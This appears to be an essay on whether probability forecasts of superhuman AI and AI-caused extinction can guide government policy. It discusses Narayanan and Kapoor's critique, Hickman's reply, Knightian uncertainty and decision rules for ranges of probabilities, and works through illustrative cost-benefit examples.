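Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones happen. They know from physics and nuclear test data how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases, and no theory predicts how technology and governments will develop.

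Even an estimate based on plenty of data may be too unreliable to guide decisions. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends its trend to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The data cover attacks that killed up to thousands of people, and the trend would have to hold for attacks millions of times larger.

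That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. A government that weighs costs against benefits would act differently depending on which estimate it accepted. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000.

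Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments owe citizens reasons. A tipster needn't explain the odds he publishes on a horse race, because anyone can ignore them. But if a government stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, people who would have benefited are entitled to ask why, and a forecast of 3% is a poor answer if the forecasters can't explain it.

### A hundred million forecasts

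Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can hide a forecaster's huge errors about small risks, so it may not be enough reason for a government to trust that forecaster. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% even to a one-in-a-million event.

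F is better, but this will hardly show in their scores. G's habit affects only one event in a hundred, and it does little harm each time because those events rarely happen anyway. Under the logarithmic score, the average gap between F and G is less than 0.0001, while luck moves a single score by about 0.3. Averaging the scores of N forecasts divides the effect of luck by √N. To be 95% sure of seeing F ahead, you would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each. With the Brier score, you would need about a trillion.

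These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If every event also had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. But nobody has a list of a thousand events that resemble extinction by AI, so the conclusion still holds even though the figure of a hundred million is too high.

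### Does the argument apply to arrival?

Estimates of the probability of superhuman AI have a somewhat better basis than estimates of the probability of extinction, because their comparison classes, though loose and open to dispute, include technologies that people tried to build. Forecasters still rely heavily on judgement because there is no theory of when superhuman AI will arrive.

The example of F and G doesn't apply to a middling probability. Suppose someone says 95% whenever the right figure is 84%. In fifty such forecasts, they would expect two or three misses and get about eight, which would usually be enough to reveal their overconfidence. An estimate of 84% also can't be too low by more than a factor of 1.2, whereas an estimate of a tiny risk can be wrong by many factors of ten in either direction.

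The same problem affects anyone who relies on the chance of "no" being tiny. A country might leave its nuclear waste in temporary storage because it expects superhuman AI to find a better solution. If one adviser puts the chance of no such AI by 2126 at 1% and another at 0.01%, the country can't tell from their track records on ordinary questions which of them is right.

The long wait for feedback is a serious problem whatever the probability, and good short-term records have so far been almost no help in judging who is right over the long term. Rewarding people for predicting one another's answers avoids the wait, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that once a tournament has published its medians, later forecasters can start from those.

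The forecaster can partly meet the demand for reasons by publishing each step of the estimate. A citizen who reasonably preferred a likelihood ratio of 5 for AI progress would arrive at 72% instead of 84%, but the difference matters only for a policy that makes sense at 84% and not at 72%.

The 84% is only the probability that superhuman AI arrives. A minister who wants to restrict AI because of that figure also needs to estimate how likely superhuman AI is to do damage and how much the restriction would help. Most of the original objections apply in full to those estimates.

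### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make the same judgements but leave them unstated. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommended policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean.

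Hickman also values seeing how forecasts change. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. A minister could have learned more from those three forecasts than from contradictory articles. But that question had an answer within three months, so the example is weaker support for using forecasts about 2126.

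The critics can answer that people can decline to act on a risk without implicitly estimating it. A court acquits a defendant when the evidence is too weak, without working out the probability of guilt. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. The critics can add that giving a number can hide a judgement too, because "12%" looks like a measurement even when it began as a feeling.

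A court's natural default is to let the defendant go, but the right default for AI is less clear. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, objected that people who don't know the risk can't be confident that leaving AI unrestricted is the safe choice, so a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that should help whatever happens, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory accident reporting. People with opposite forecasts can support these measures. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project found that they agreed on many policy priorities.

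Other measures help in one future and do harm in another. Releasing powerful models openly stops a few companies from controlling the technology, but it could also make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting open release for now, while being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if superintelligence probably won't arrive before governments can change course. Hickman is therefore right about such policies. Anyone who chooses between them relies on some view of what is likely and when, although that view can be much vaguer than "84%".

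### Risk and uncertainty

People who think superhuman AI is too unpredictable for a number often say it involves "Knightian uncertainty". In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where we know how often each outcome occurs, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who has to estimate whether the expansion will pay and how far to trust that estimate.

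An insurer of 100,000 houses can predict its total losses fairly well and treat them as a regular cost, but it can't do this for a one-off event.

Scott Alexander has argued that the distinction between Knightian uncertainty and ordinary risk makes no difference to what anyone should do. A bank loses the same dollars whichever one causes the loss, so it should act on its best estimate in both cases. Knight mostly agreed about single decisions, writing that the distinction makes no difference to conduct when "an individual instance only is at issue". If you know only that an urn contains red and black balls and you have to bet, he thought you would have to treat the colours as equally likely.

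He had some reservations about using such a number to guide decisions. A person's good and bad guesses partly cancel out over many decisions, but they can't if a single decision puts the person's whole fortune or life at stake. A government choosing how to handle superhuman AI may be in that position.

Many people treat a known probability differently from an unknown one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a well-known example from Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A.

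No single probability can explain this preference. Somebody who prefers urn A when betting on black must think black has less than a 50% chance in urn B, and if they also prefer urn A when betting on red, they must think the same of red. But the two chances have to add up to 100%. Alexander would call the preference a mistake, while Gilboa and Schmeidler treat it as a reasonable response to having too little information to settle on one probability.

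### When 60% and 95% lead to the same choice

A decision often requires much less than an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion today and would prevent a loss of $20 billion if superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2126. If p is the probability of arrival, the precaution saves $20 billion × p on average, so it is worth buying if:

20 × p > 1, or p > 5%

Someone who puts the probability at 60% expects to gain $11 billion after paying for the precaution, and someone who puts it at 95% expects to gain $18 billion. Both should buy it, and so should someone at 9%, the low end of the range for the forecaster's starting number. The minister only has to defend to the public the claim that the probability is above 5%, which is much weaker than the claim that it is 84%.

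The threshold is the cost divided by the loss prevented, so it rises if the precaution does less good:

| Average loss prevented if superhuman AI arrives | Precaution worth buying above | Do 60% and 95% lead to the same choice? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 5% | Yes |
| $10 billion | 10% | Yes |
| $2 billion | 50% | Yes |
| $1.25 billion | 80% | No |

The $20 billion is also a guess, and can easily be a worse one than the guess about arrival. If superhuman AI would cause the loss in only one case in ten, the average loss prevented falls to $2 billion and the threshold rises to 50%. The threshold also depends on when the loss would happen. At 3% interest, $20 billion in 2100 is worth about $2.2 billion today, which by itself raises the threshold to about 45%.

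Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that policies can change the probability itself. The forecaster's 84% already accounts for some chance that governments ban superhuman AI. A government considering a ban can't use that figure, because it partly reflects a guess about what the government will decide. The government needs one probability of arrival with the ban and another without it.

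### Choosing with a range

A minister who can't settle on one number can still use a range. If the range is 70% to 95%, all of it is above the 5% threshold, and the minister should buy the $1 billion precaution. The choice is harder if the range includes 5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares holding a range to being a committee whose members each hold a different probability and may disagree about what to do.

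Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing between options when the probability is given as a range. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) compares three. All three reject an option if another does better under every probability in the range. If the range shrinks to a single number, they all recommend the option with the best average result. They can differ when probabilities in the range favor different options.

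Suppose a sceptical minister's range runs from 1% to 30%. Buying the precaution costs $1 billion whatever happens. Not buying it costs an average of $0.2 billion if the probability is 1%, and $6 billion if it is 30%. Three rules give these answers:

| Rule | Advice to the sceptical minister |
|---|---|
| Choose the option with the best worst case | Buy it, because $1 billion is less than $6 billion |
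| Choose anything that isn't worse than another option under every probability | Either choice is allowed |
| Keep to the current plan unless another is better under every probability | Don't buy it, but don't cancel it if an earlier minister already has |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory leads to the first of these rules, which also explains the preference for urn A. A bet on urn A is worth $50 on average, whereas a bet on urn B is worth nothing if that urn contains none of your colour. The rule that allows either choice is called maximality, and *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents it as a natural way to extend ordinary averaging to ranges. The preference for the current plan comes from Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory*. Bewley considers it crucial to his theory, though he doubts that Knight had quite the same thing in mind.

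Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case average loss can give different answers depending on where the range of probabilities ends. Suppose a restriction on AI prevents a loss of $20 billion if superhuman AI arrives but wastes $10 billion if it doesn't. With a range of 10% to 60%, the worst average loss is $9 billion with the restriction and $12 billion without it, so the rule favours the restriction. If the range stops at 40%, the worst average loss without the restriction falls to $8 billion, and the rule favours not restricting AI. The minister would have to defend an upper limit of 40% or 60%, which is no easier than defending a single number.

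### When the date matters

The century figure is useless for many decisions because they depend on the chance that superhuman AI arrives by some earlier date. Suppose a finance ministry is considering building a $200 million college for tax inspectors. The college will bring in $500 million of extra tax if the country still needs human inspectors at the end of 2040, and nothing if superhuman AI has arrived by then. It is worth building if the chance of arrival by that date is below 60%, because 40% of $500 million is $200 million.

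Here are three people who all give superhuman AI an 84% chance by 2126:

| | Chance by the end of 2040 | Average gain or loss from the college |
|---|---|---|
| Expects it late | 10% | Gain of $250 million |
| The illustrative forecaster | 42% | Gain of $90 million |
| Expects it soon | 75% | Loss of $75 million |

The forecasters' agreement about the century doesn't help the ministry. If an official used the 84% by mistake, the college would appear to lose $120 million, and the ministry would cancel a project that two of the three forecasters think is worthwhile.

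Narayanan and Kapoor object much less to forecasts of nearer and more specific milestones, because people can check them and learn who forecasts well. They still warn that the wording can make such forecasts useless. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A ministry can't judge from such exam results whether AI can replace its staff.

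The ministry should therefore estimate the probability of an AI that can check tax returns better and more cheaply than tax inspectors. Such an AI would leave the college without students even if it could do nothing else, and it could arrive decades before superhuman general AI.
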